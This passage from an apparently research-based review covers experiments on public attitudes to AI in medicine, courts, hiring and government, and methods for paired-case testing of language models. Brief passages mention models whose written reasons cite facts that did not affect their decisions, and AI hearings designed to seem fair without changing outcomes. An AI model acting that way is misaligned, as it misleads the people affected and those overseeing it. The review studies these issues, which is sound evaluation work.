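Every average is above 4, so participants preferred the computer on average. Pezzo and Beckstead calculated a plausible lower limit for each true average, assuming groups of equal size, and all six limits were above 4. The lowest was 4.07, for the slightly better skin cancer screening. Accuracy accounted for 45 to 48 per cent of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside the other factor, while the choice between a human and a computer accounted for only 13 to 22 per cent.

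The two groups disagree because they made different comparisons. Longoni and colleagues found that people were less enthusiastic about a better computer than about a better doctor. Pezzo and Beckstead compared the better computer with the worse doctor whom the patient would otherwise see. Both comparisons are sound, but a patient deciding where to go has to make the second.

Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They effectively conceded most of the point by calling the resistance "compensatory", meaning that it is one drawback among other considerations and that enough accuracy, or a low enough price, can outweigh it.

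In their rejoinder *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) argued that readers had missed that the resistance depended on equal accuracy. None of the more than 25 articles they knew of that cited the original paper mentioned this condition, and a few cited the paper as evidence that people reject even a more accurate AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) still uses skin cancer as its example of patients who often prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI, although in study 3A the much more accurate computer got the highest rating in the table.

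The rejoinder also raised the harder problem that someone who feels unique may not believe an accuracy figure applies to her, and she could be right. Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are medically unusual. The AI correctly assesses 855 of the ordinary patients and 15 of the unusual ones, or 87 per cent overall. The doctor correctly assesses 770 ordinary patients and 40 unusual ones, or 81 per cent overall. An unusual patient should still choose the doctor, who correctly assesses 80 per cent of unusual patients, compared with 30 per cent for the AI.

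This reasoning helps only the 50 unusual patients, and feeling unique is poor evidence of being one of them. An ordinary patient who follows it trades a 90 per cent chance of a correct answer for an 81 per cent chance. Patients could choose sensibly if clinics published accuracy on unusual cases separately, but they can't tell from an overall figure whether their fear is justified.

### What people believe about doctors

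Patients who worry about uniqueness neglect are comparing AI with doctors, so they can be wrong by overrating doctors as well as by underrating AI. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found signs of overrating in five experiments with 2,699 participants. People thought they understood doctors' medical decisions better than those made by algorithms. This understanding was partly an illusion, because participants rated it lower after they had to explain how a doctor examines a skin scan.

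The illusion made people more reluctant to use an algorithm, and a brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing. The researchers also tested an explanation in Google adverts for a real skin cancer app. The adverts appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked about twice as often on the version that explained that the app compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. They did so even though judging one person's mole by its resemblance to other people's might have alarmed anyone afraid of being treated as an average case. Clicking on an advert takes little commitment, but the result suggests that some of the fear is discomfort with an unfamiliar process and has little to do with generalisation.

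People may also overestimate how much attention doctors pay to a patient's life. A patient who avoids AI for fear of being overlooked may be comparing it with a doctor who would ask about a lost job, but many of the doctors in Weiner's experiment did not ask.

### The same advice with different labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) isolated the effect of the word "AI" by keeping the advice the same and changing its supposed source. Its two experiments had 2,280 participants in total. Everyone read the same four exchanges, in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received an answer. The researchers had drafted the answers with ChatGPT, and a doctor had edited them. Some participants believed that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI had, and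 some that a doctor had written them with an AI.

In the first experiment, people rated answers labelled as coming from AI as less reliable and less empathetic than those labelled as coming from a doctor, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. These differences are small enough that, in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who believed a doctor had written the advice would give the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. In the second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK, participants were also less willing to follow advice that they thought involved AI.

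Participants' behaviour didn't match their ratings. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19 per cent did so whether they thought the answers came from a doctor or an AI, and 23 per cent did when they thought the answers came from both, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving a link is easier than acting on medical advice, but the result suggests that people who rate AI lower may still want to try it.

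Reis and colleagues mention uniqueness neglect as a possible reason for the lower ratings, but they did not measure it, and there is some reason to doubt that it was the main one. In study 8, the reluctance disappeared when participants chose for someone else. Reis and colleagues' participants were reading answers to other people's questions, yet they still preferred doctors. Something besides fear for their own circumstances probably contributed to that preference, although the situations differ because Reis and colleagues asked participants to take the patient's perspective.

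The preference for doctors can reverse when answers carry no label. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants could not tell a language model's answers from a doctor's and preferred the model's. They rated even its low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctor's. So the label causes the negative reaction in label experiments. But people who can't spot a wrong answer probably can't spot one that ignores the patient's circumstances either, so high ratings from patients don't show that a system considers those circumstances.

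### Doctors who use AI

Study 9 suggested an easy remedy: keep a doctor in charge. Later experiments only partly support this. In both experiments by Reis and colleagues, advice from a doctor working with an AI did no better than advice from an AI alone.

Han (2026), in *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, ran a study much like the 2019 work, with skin cancer screening by a doctor, an AI or both. Participants were less willing to use the AI than the doctor, and their willingness to use the combination did not differ significantly from either. They trusted the doctor most, the combination less and the AI least. They were also more likely to want a second opinion when AI was involved, and they worried more about a missed cancer than a false alarm. A patient could worry about a missed cancer without thinking that her case was special.

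Other experiments suggest that merely mentioning AI lowers people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. This held even when the doctor used AI only for administration, and the ratings for administrative and diagnostic AI did not differ significantly. Uniqueness neglect is an unlikely explanation for the result on administrative AI, because software that does paperwork doesn't decide anyone's treatment. By contrast, *More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026), a national experiment on family doctors in China, found that people's intention to seek care held fairly steady at low levels of AI use and dropped sharply once the AI became the main decision-maker.

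*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) measured uniqueness neglect directly. In two experiments, 489 and 570 people in Germany, most of them in their twenties, imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions an AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account."

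In the first experiment, average agreement was 2.96 for a doctor without AI, 2.93 when the AI highlighted images and 3.24 when it suggested a diagnosis. All three are below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant did not expect the doctor to ignore their circumstances. The rise of about 0.3 for a suggested diagnosis is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misremembered what the AI did. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not change significantly.

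The second experiment also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. If the doctor saw it together with the images, an AI that suggested a diagnosis raised uniqueness neglect by 0.67 points compared with one that used highlighting. If the doctor first formed an independent opinion, the gap shrank to 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants' comments help to explain this. One wrote that "the uniqueness of diseases cannot be determined by an AI", and many worried that doctors would rely too much on AI. They wanted the doctor to think about their case before seeing the AI's answer. This demand is more specific than having a human sign the result, and harder for a doctor who is short of time to meet.

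### Whether the fear has weakened

People's distrust of AI in general seems to have weakened. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants, covering many uses besides medicine. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably. The gap was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in judgments of performance and competence.

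That average combines very different results for different kinds of decision. In *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. Many people want personal treatment in medicine, so a decline in aversion across all uses may not extend to it. The analysis supports the idea behind uniqueness neglect, although decisions that seem to need personal treatment also tend to differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake.

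There is little evidence that the fear fades fastest among people who already use chatbots, even though they have seen a machine respond to their own words. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), participants read the same kinds of advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and rated the human nurse as more competent and more benevolent than either AI. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* gives the sample as 1,502 American adults. Participants with more experience of AI gave higher ratings to every source, including the human nurse, so experience did not specifically improve their opinion of AI. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse's competence higher, and the human nurse's lower, than less sceptical participants did.

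Frequent AI users gave health chatbots higher ratings in *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (2026). But the study compared people at a single point in time, and frequent users may be younger, better educated or fonder of technology.

In experiments published from 2024 to 2026, patients still preferred doctors, usually by a modest margin. It is unknown whether uniqueness neglect has declined, because few of these experiments measured it and those that did used different scenarios and groups of people. The low scores in Germany suggest that the fear is mild among young adults when a doctor remains in charge, but there is no comparable figure from 2019. To find out whether the fear has declined, researchers would have to ask similar groups the same question over several years and include a scenario in which the AI decides alone.

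## Experiments on attitudes to AI in courts, hiring and government

Defendants can't choose a different court, so researchers who study attitudes to AI judges and officials tend to ask whether a decision seems fair rather than whether people would use the service. Most measure **procedural fairness**, which is how fair the decision process seems, apart from its outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to accept its result and obey the law. If an AI judge seemed unfair, people might therefore be less willing to do either, even if it decided every case correctly.

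### The human-AI fairness gap

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments about a man called John Smith, who receives an unfavourable decision every time. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories. John is refused a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera that he says has a smudged lens, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. The bail story described both the human and the algorithm as very accurate predictors that already had information about John's background, convictions and any extenuating circumstances.

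Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. Chen and colleagues call this difference the **human-AI fairness gap**. In the second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation.

John's hearing before the algorithm consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. It would be natural to expect people to find this pointless, but it raised their ratings. So did reasoning that was easy to follow. These are the average ratings from the second experiment:

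| Version of the story | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing helped the human judge at least as much as the AI, so the gap did not narrow when both held one. The slight widening in the table could be due to chance. The gap closes only if the AI judge offers something the human does not: an AI that held a hearing and reasoned in a way people could follow did about as well as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It may be realistic where overworked courts decide small claims or bail from written documents alone, but it does little for someone who would otherwise have had a proper hearing before a human judge.

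In the version with easy reasoning, participants were told that the decider had used a flowchart. Like the list of mitigating factors in *Lockett*, a flowchart can't take account of anything its designer left out. Participants still thought it fairer than a process too complex to describe in simple terms. People may want a judge to respond to individual circumstances, but they also want to see how the judge decided, and the procedure that is easiest to understand may be less responsive to those circumstances.

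### Why an AI judge seems less fair

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often the decider was correct, whether it had considered all relevant facts (which they call thoroughness), whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had a good opportunity to argue his case. They then used mediation analysis, as Longoni and colleagues had done for medical AI, to estimate how much of the gap each belief accounted for. Accuracy accounted for 29 per cent, thoroughness for 27, understanding for 12 and having a voice for only 2.

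They call accuracy and thoroughness "hard" factors, and understanding and voice "soft" ones, where humans are more likely to keep an advantage. They think better technology could shrink or even reverse the gap, because the hard factors matter more.

A different grouping of these beliefs makes more sense for studying uniqueness neglect. Doubting that the algorithm considered all the relevant facts, or that it understood John's perspective, is close to the fear of being overlooked. Together these two doubts account for 39 per cent of the gap, more than accuracy does. Participants held them even after reading that the algorithm had information about John's background and any extenuating circumstances, so they apparently did not assume that an algorithm would give proper weight to the facts it had.

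But the support is only partial, because the question about thoroughness wasn't about anything peculiar to John. An algorithm that ignored his previous convictions, which every bail judge considers, would also have failed to consider all relevant facts. Beliefs about thoroughness and accuracy also overlap, since anyone who expects an algorithm to overlook facts will also expect it to make more mistakes. And like the medical analysis, this one can't prove that the beliefs caused the lower ratings, although the researchers adjusted for participants' general trust in legal authorities.

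### Being reduced to numbers at work

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made identical ones. The results suggest that this was because they assumed the algorithm reduced people to what could be counted and left out personal qualities and context. They therefore believed it used less accurate information, which made the procedure seem less fair.

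Suppose a saleswoman's figures fall in the quarter when she is training two new colleagues. A manager would probably know the reason, but an employee might reasonably assume that software would take only the fall into account. If the software uses only sales figures, the employee is right. This is awkward for employers who buy such systems to remove managers' biases, because staff may think the same change makes decisions less fair.

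Lavanchy and colleagues found a similar belief among people who imagined applying for a job, in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (2023). Participants thought selection by an algorithm alone was less fair than selection by a human, with or without an algorithm's help, even when the outcome was in their favour. The researchers suggest that applicants doubt an algorithm can recognise what is unique about them. The evidence therefore points fairly directly to uniqueness neglect as at least one reason people see algorithmic hiring as less fair.

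### Cases that seem to need sympathy

If people fear that AI will overlook individual circumstances, they should trust it least when those circumstances are complicated. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two experiments, with 608 and 1,214 Americans, using three versions of a divorce case. In the simple version, the couple agreed on everything and shared their property equally. The second version added technical complications, such as a mortgage, an inheritance and unequal shares, and the third added emotional ones, such as the partner's mental health problems.

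Participants trusted the human judge more in every version, by about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. Emotional complications lowered their trust in the algorithm further, but technical ones did not. This looks like a belief that machines can handle complicated facts but not feelings. A general fear that machines overlook individual circumstances would not easily explain it, because an inheritance is just as particular to a couple as a mental illness. The researchers intended the added details not to affect the outcome of the case, so a judge who ignored them would have made no error.

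The difference in trust between human and algorithmic judges depended little on the type of case. When Yalcin and colleagues pooled three experiments with 3,039 people, the type of judge explained about 7 per cent of the variation in trust, and the interaction between type of judge and type of case explained 0.3 per cent. The type of case also made no detectable difference to how much an algorithmic judge reduced people's willingness to go to court. In the second experiment, willingness to submit the divorce case averaged 8.3 out of 11 with a human judge and 5.4 with an algorithm, although participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper.

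In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, where the judge had to weigh John's character and the stress he was under. We would expect this order if people wanted a human for the more personal decisions, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In Japan, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, expected people to side with a human judge over an AI when there were mitigating circumstances, but found no sign of this. Participants acted as jurors in a murder case and chose between a suspended sentence and prison on a scale from 1 to 8. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either to escape his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed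 his mother, who in one version was terminally ill and wanted to die. A judge and an AI had the same information about the defendant, but in every case one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence.

Mitigating circumstances made participants much more lenient, with averages of 3.4 against 5.2 in the first experiment and 3.6 against 6.0 in the second. But which sentence came from the judge and which from the AI made no significant difference. Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may treat the two opinions as equals. However, the two opinions always opposed each other, so the design can't distinguish jurors who gave them equal weight from jurors who ignored both. It seems quite likely that jurors ignored both, since they had read the facts and could form their own view. More than half of each sample failed at least one check on whether they had read the story properly,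 which left 787 of 1,735 people in the first analysis and 860 of 1,731 in the second.

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, tested more directly what people want from an AI judge. 793 students in Switzerland read about an AI that decides alone whether to convict someone of a minor assault. Schenk varied whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim and let this influence its decision. Consistency made the AI more acceptable by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and empathy by 0.45. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students who valued their ties to other people highly as to those who valued them little.

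Consistency and empathy, which Schenk presents as conflicting ideals, can be compatible. An AI that reduced the penalty for every defendant who had acted out of fear would be consistent and would still respond to the reasons behind the act. The two ideals do conflict if empathy means favouring whoever wins the judge's sympathy. Schenk's experiment did not include a human judge, so it shows which features make an AI judge more acceptable but not whether they would make it as acceptable as a human one.

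### How much human involvement people want

In government, the practical choice is usually not between a human and a machine but between different ways of combining them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, gave 1,598 Americans three examples: deciding where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Participants rated the procedure without knowing any outcome. Each of them read about one of four arrangements, and these were the average fairness ratings, from 1 to 7:

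| Who decides | Police patrols | School places | Refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human who always analyses the case as well as the computer | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human who usually relies on the computer | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Computer alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People rated a human and a computer working together highest, partly because they expected this to be the most accurate. They rated the computer alone lowest, though still above the midpoint of 4. A human who usually accepted the computer's answer was rated about as highly overall as a human working alone. This is worrying if Vos's doubts about human checking are right, because the public may be satisfied with a human who contributes little.

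The police example shows no gap between the human and the computer, mostly because the human scores 0.64 points lower for patrols than for school places. The computer's rating is nearly as high for patrols as for school places. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd. That explains the result better than uniqueness neglect does, even though this is the only one of the three examples in which nobody's personal circumstances are at issue, since the computer predicts violent crime in areas of a city.

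Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results on accuracy conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. Their participants thought the computer alone was about as accurate as the human alone, and adjusting for beliefs about accuracy hardly changed the computer's lower fairness rating. One possible reason is that Chen's participants had just read that John lost, which may have made them doubt the algorithm, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants saw no result. Neither team tested this. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also did not ask whether the computer would consider all the relevant facts, so beliefs about this could account for some of the unexplained dislike.

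In a recent experiment on legal decisions, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair than the human's in its procedure and in its treatment of people, but rated the joint decision much like the human's. The sample was small for showing that two groups are alike, because with equal groups of 88 the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the gap in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. Still, the result agrees with the one on government decisions and differs from the medical experiments by Reis and colleagues, in which a doctor working with an AI did no better than an AI alone.

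### Reasons that refer to the case

Hearings raised ratings for both human and AI judges, but reasons that refer to the particular case seem to raise ratings more for AI than for humans. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about a nursery place, admission to a master's course and a refugee's request to move nearer his sister. Each letter either was signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reasons, some mentioned only the "applicable regulations", some stated the general rule, and some applied the rule to the applicant.

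When the letter gave no reasons, participants rated the automated decision about 0.6 points lower for fairness than the human one on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.17 when the letter explained what had decided the case, and 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. Both explanations improved the ratings of human decisions too, but by less. Stating the general rule or merely mentioning regulations also made decisions seem fairer, but most of the gap remained.

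This is the best evidence from these experiments on government that a fear of being overlooked contributes to the gap, because the researchers randomised whether people saw a sign of individual attention. It took very little to reassure people. The nursery letter explained that the mother's chosen nurseries had no free places, which a simple program could have filled in from a spreadsheet. It gave no hint that anyone, or anything, had considered her circumstances beyond her list of nurseries.

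In Chen and colleagues' experiment, describing the reasoning as easy to follow had no such effect on the gap. This may be because their participants read only that someone could work out how each factor had counted, while Henning and Langenbach's participants read the actual reason.

### Invented deciders and real ones

Some experiments have found the opposite preference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe one in which students thought an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. They also describe one in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police had few Black members. In a study of public employees, people thought algorithms fairer for simple tasks and humans fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify. People seem to compare the machine with the particular human they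 would otherwise face, and some have good reason to expect little from that human. Watamura and colleagues suspect that studies finding no aversion to algorithms are less likely to be published, in which case the gap in published studies is larger than the true one.

As in the medical experiments, participants judged a fictional decider by its label, so their ratings don't show how any real system treats individual circumstances. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach deliberately left the workings of their computer vague, since the public would rarely know them. Schenk's text told participants that the AI could empathise. Most of the stories described an "algorithm" or a "computer", which a reader might picture as a scoring formula. None let participants put their own case to a language model and see whether it responded.

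A procedure can also seem fairer without taking any more account of the case. John's hearing raised the fairness ratings, even though he lost with or without one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit this by designing long AI hearings that never change the outcome.

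## How to test whether a model responds to the facts of a case

To test whether a model would help the claimant with five paydays, a researcher can write two versions of her file, both showing an income of 2,001 dollars for the month. In the first version she is paid weekly and the month had five paydays, while in the second she earns 2,001 dollars every month. If the policy averages pay over the year, the model should grant the first claim and refuse the second.

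In a **paired-case test**, the tester gives a model two versions of a case that differ in one detail and compares the decisions. The tester doesn't need to know how the model works internally, so outsiders can run the test on a commercial system.

### From software testing to language models

The idea comes from software testing and is older than language models. Testers usually check a program by comparing its output with the right answer, but for many programs nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way around this in a report now available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) uses squaring as an example. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,391 can still check that the program gives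 the same result for −7,391.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to programs that process language. "Invariance" tests make an edit that should not change the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. "Directional" tests make an edit that should change the output in a known direction. A commercial Google program that rated the mood of tweets changed its rating in 20.8 per cent of tests in which only a place name changed. In 34.6 per cent of tests that added a hostile remark, its rating became more positive.

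For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, published the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit existing test questions by hand, usually in ways that changed the right answer. A model passed only if it got every version right, and scores fell by up to 25 per cent. They warned that such tests can reveal a failure but can't prove success, because nobody can write every possible edit.

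Edits can also go wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, which failed 18 per cent on average. But when they checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only about 62 per cent were real, according to Terragni. Some of the others occurred because a paraphrase had accidentally changed the meaning.

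### Three rates

A tester needs three numbers, each of them a share of cases in which the decision changes:

- **R**, when a relevant detail changes
- **I**, when an irrelevant detail changes
- **N**, when nothing changes and the model simply gets the identical case again

N is the **run-to-run noise**. If a model changes its decision on 12 of 100 cases when they are rerun unchanged, about 12 of the changes that follow an edit to those cases might have happened anyway. R − N therefore measures **case responsiveness**, and I − N measures **distraction**, the tendency to react to things that should make no difference.

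Noise can be considerable even when testers try to remove it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard questions to three models 20 times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Across the 20 runs, Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. These models are now old, and the figures are higher than N would be, because 20 runs give more chances to disagree than two. Two runs picked at random would differ 44 per cent of the time on a question that split 14 to 6, and 10 per cent of the time on one that split 19 to 1.

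R is harder to interpret because a decision can change in the wrong direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) edited written answers so that each should go from passing a requirement to failing it, or the reverse, and tested whether models grading the answers changed their verdicts. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed as it should in 37.7 per cent and the opposite way in 17.8 per cent. Counting every change would put R at about 56 per cent, even though about a third of those changes were mistakes.

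Testers who know the right answer to both versions can avoid this by counting the pairs in which the model gets both right. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this for 40 "decision models", which choose from fixed options and give each a probability. The researchers' company, StartLux, makes two of the models. In one pair, a shopper wants to pay less than 500.84 kronor including shipping. A small change in the shipping fee moves the total from 500.83 to 500.85, much like the claimant's extra dollar. A model from Perplexity put the probability of "yes" at 0.86 for the cheaper offer and 0.84 for the more expensive one, so it accepted both. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that reasons before answering, gave 1.00 and 0.00.

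Another model, Kev 27B, got 70.6 per cent of individual items right but got every item right in only 44.2 per cent of the groups of related cases. On an earlier version of the test, its answers never changed on a rerun, but 6.6 per cent of them changed when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, so a model can give perfectly repeatable answers that still depend on irrelevant details.

### An invented example

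The figures in this example are invented. For each of 100 cases, testers write a relevant edit that should reverse the decision under the policy, and an irrelevant edit of similar length. They give the originals and both edited versions to two models and a panel of human officials, then repeat the originals. The officials see the repeats weeks later, mixed in with other files, so they are less likely to remember them. Every decision that changes after a relevant edit changes in the right direction.

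| Decider | R | I | N | Case responsiveness (R − N) | Distraction (I − N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 18 | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| Model B | 30 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| Human panel | 55 | 25 | 20 | 35 | 5 |

An office that cared mainly about consistency would buy model B, which rarely changes its decision on a rerun or because of an irrelevant detail. But B misses 70 of the 100 relevant facts, while model A misses 38 and the human panel 45.

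A low I is therefore a good sign only when R is high. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories barely affected how eight models applied fixed institutional rules. The rules required the models to ignore the stories, but a model that ignored everything would also have passed.

The simple subtraction somewhat understates how often noisy deciders respond, because noise can also hide a real response by switching a decision back. If noise affects all cases equally and there are only two possible decisions, the share of cases in which the decider really responds is (R − N) / (1 − 2N). This gives 66 per cent for A, 58 per cent for the panel and 29 per cent for B. The order stays the same, but the panel comes closer to A.

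A different 100 cases would have given somewhat different figures. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, in 95 per cent of repeated studies, it would contain the true value. For A's case responsiveness, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 0.058. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 11 points, so the interval runs from 39 to 61. The same calculation gives 19 to 37 for B and 22 to 48 for the panel.

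A's lead over B is 22 points, with an interval of 7 to 37, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the panel is 15 points, with an interval of −2 to 32, so the office can't yet say that A responds to relevant facts better than its own officials do. A's distraction was measured at 6 points but could be zero, since its interval runs from −4 to 16. Testing 400 cases instead of 100 would halve the width of these intervals.

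This formula treats the edited cases and the reruns as separate samples, although they come from the same 100 files. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, keep them paired by using the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 files at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two rates. It repeats this 1,000 times to measure how much the difference varies. Another option is McNemar's test for matched pairs, which uses only the files whose decision changed in one condition but not the other. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) mentions this test as a way to detect sensitivity to superficial wording.

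Suppose B also gives written reasons and mentions the changed fact in 95 of its 100 answers. It changed only 30 decisions, so in at least 65 cases it mentioned the fact and decided as before. Someone who read only the reasons would overestimate how often the fact affected B's decisions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by models, therefore measures whether a model names a legal authority separately from whether changing that authority changes the model's verdict.

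### Edits that change more than one thing

Any edit to a fact also changes the wording, and models can react to wording alone. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

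Subtracting N would not have revealed this. Yang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier medical study, testing how gender and writing style affected three kinds of decision by two models. Of the 24 effects, 14 exceeded run-to-run noise, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases. Paraphrases that altered more of the text also changed more answers. On whether a patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent. A fair comparison therefore needs a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the edit.

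A decision that depends on phrasing is still bad for the person affected, so I − N remains a reasonable measure of distraction, though it doesn't show which feature of the edit caused the distraction. With relevant edits, the comparison guards against mistaking a reaction to new words for a reaction to a new fact. In the invented example, the irrelevant edits are of similar length, and A's R of 62 is still 44 points above its I of 18.

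Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made both kinds of mistake. They added a phrase giving the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions, and six models changed their answers in 20.3 per cent of 5,400 comparisons. They ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary, but did not subtract the changes that rerunning the same question would have produced. The phrase also gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the program did not recognise an age at the start of the question. One edited question began with a "45-year-old white male" who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". A changed answer to such a question may reflect confusion rather than bias.

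Having models write the edits would save work, but most attempts failed when Purkayastha and colleagues tried it. They asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer right, and only a quarter of the 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, the model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In more than half of the failures, the model gave the same answer to the edited case as before. No clinician checked whether the edit was too weak or the model had ignored a good one. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits without looking at a model's answers.

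### Graded changes, rare facts and combinations

Altering a fact in steps shows how large a change it takes to alter the decision, which a single edit can't show. For the benefit claim, testers might set average monthly income at 1,700, 1,950, 1,999, 2,001 and 2,300 dollars. A model that applies the limit correctly should switch from granting to refusing between 1,999 and 2,001. If it starts refusing at 1,950, it is treating incomes close to the limit as over it. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) applies the same principle by reporting the share of answers that changed at each strength of edit.

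In other decisions, the outcome should change gradually with the facts. A defendant who repays half of what he stole should perhaps get a somewhat shorter sentence, and one who repays everything an even shorter one. For these decisions, testers should measure how much the sentence changes in months, because counting changed decisions would treat a reduction of one week the same as a reduction of two years.

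Counting changed decisions can also miss a shift in the model's scores that doesn't cross the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues had a model sort 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, and swapped the gender in each. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but the scores shifted towards "nurse" when the person became a woman. Such a shift matters if an official sees the score, or if many cases lie near the threshold.

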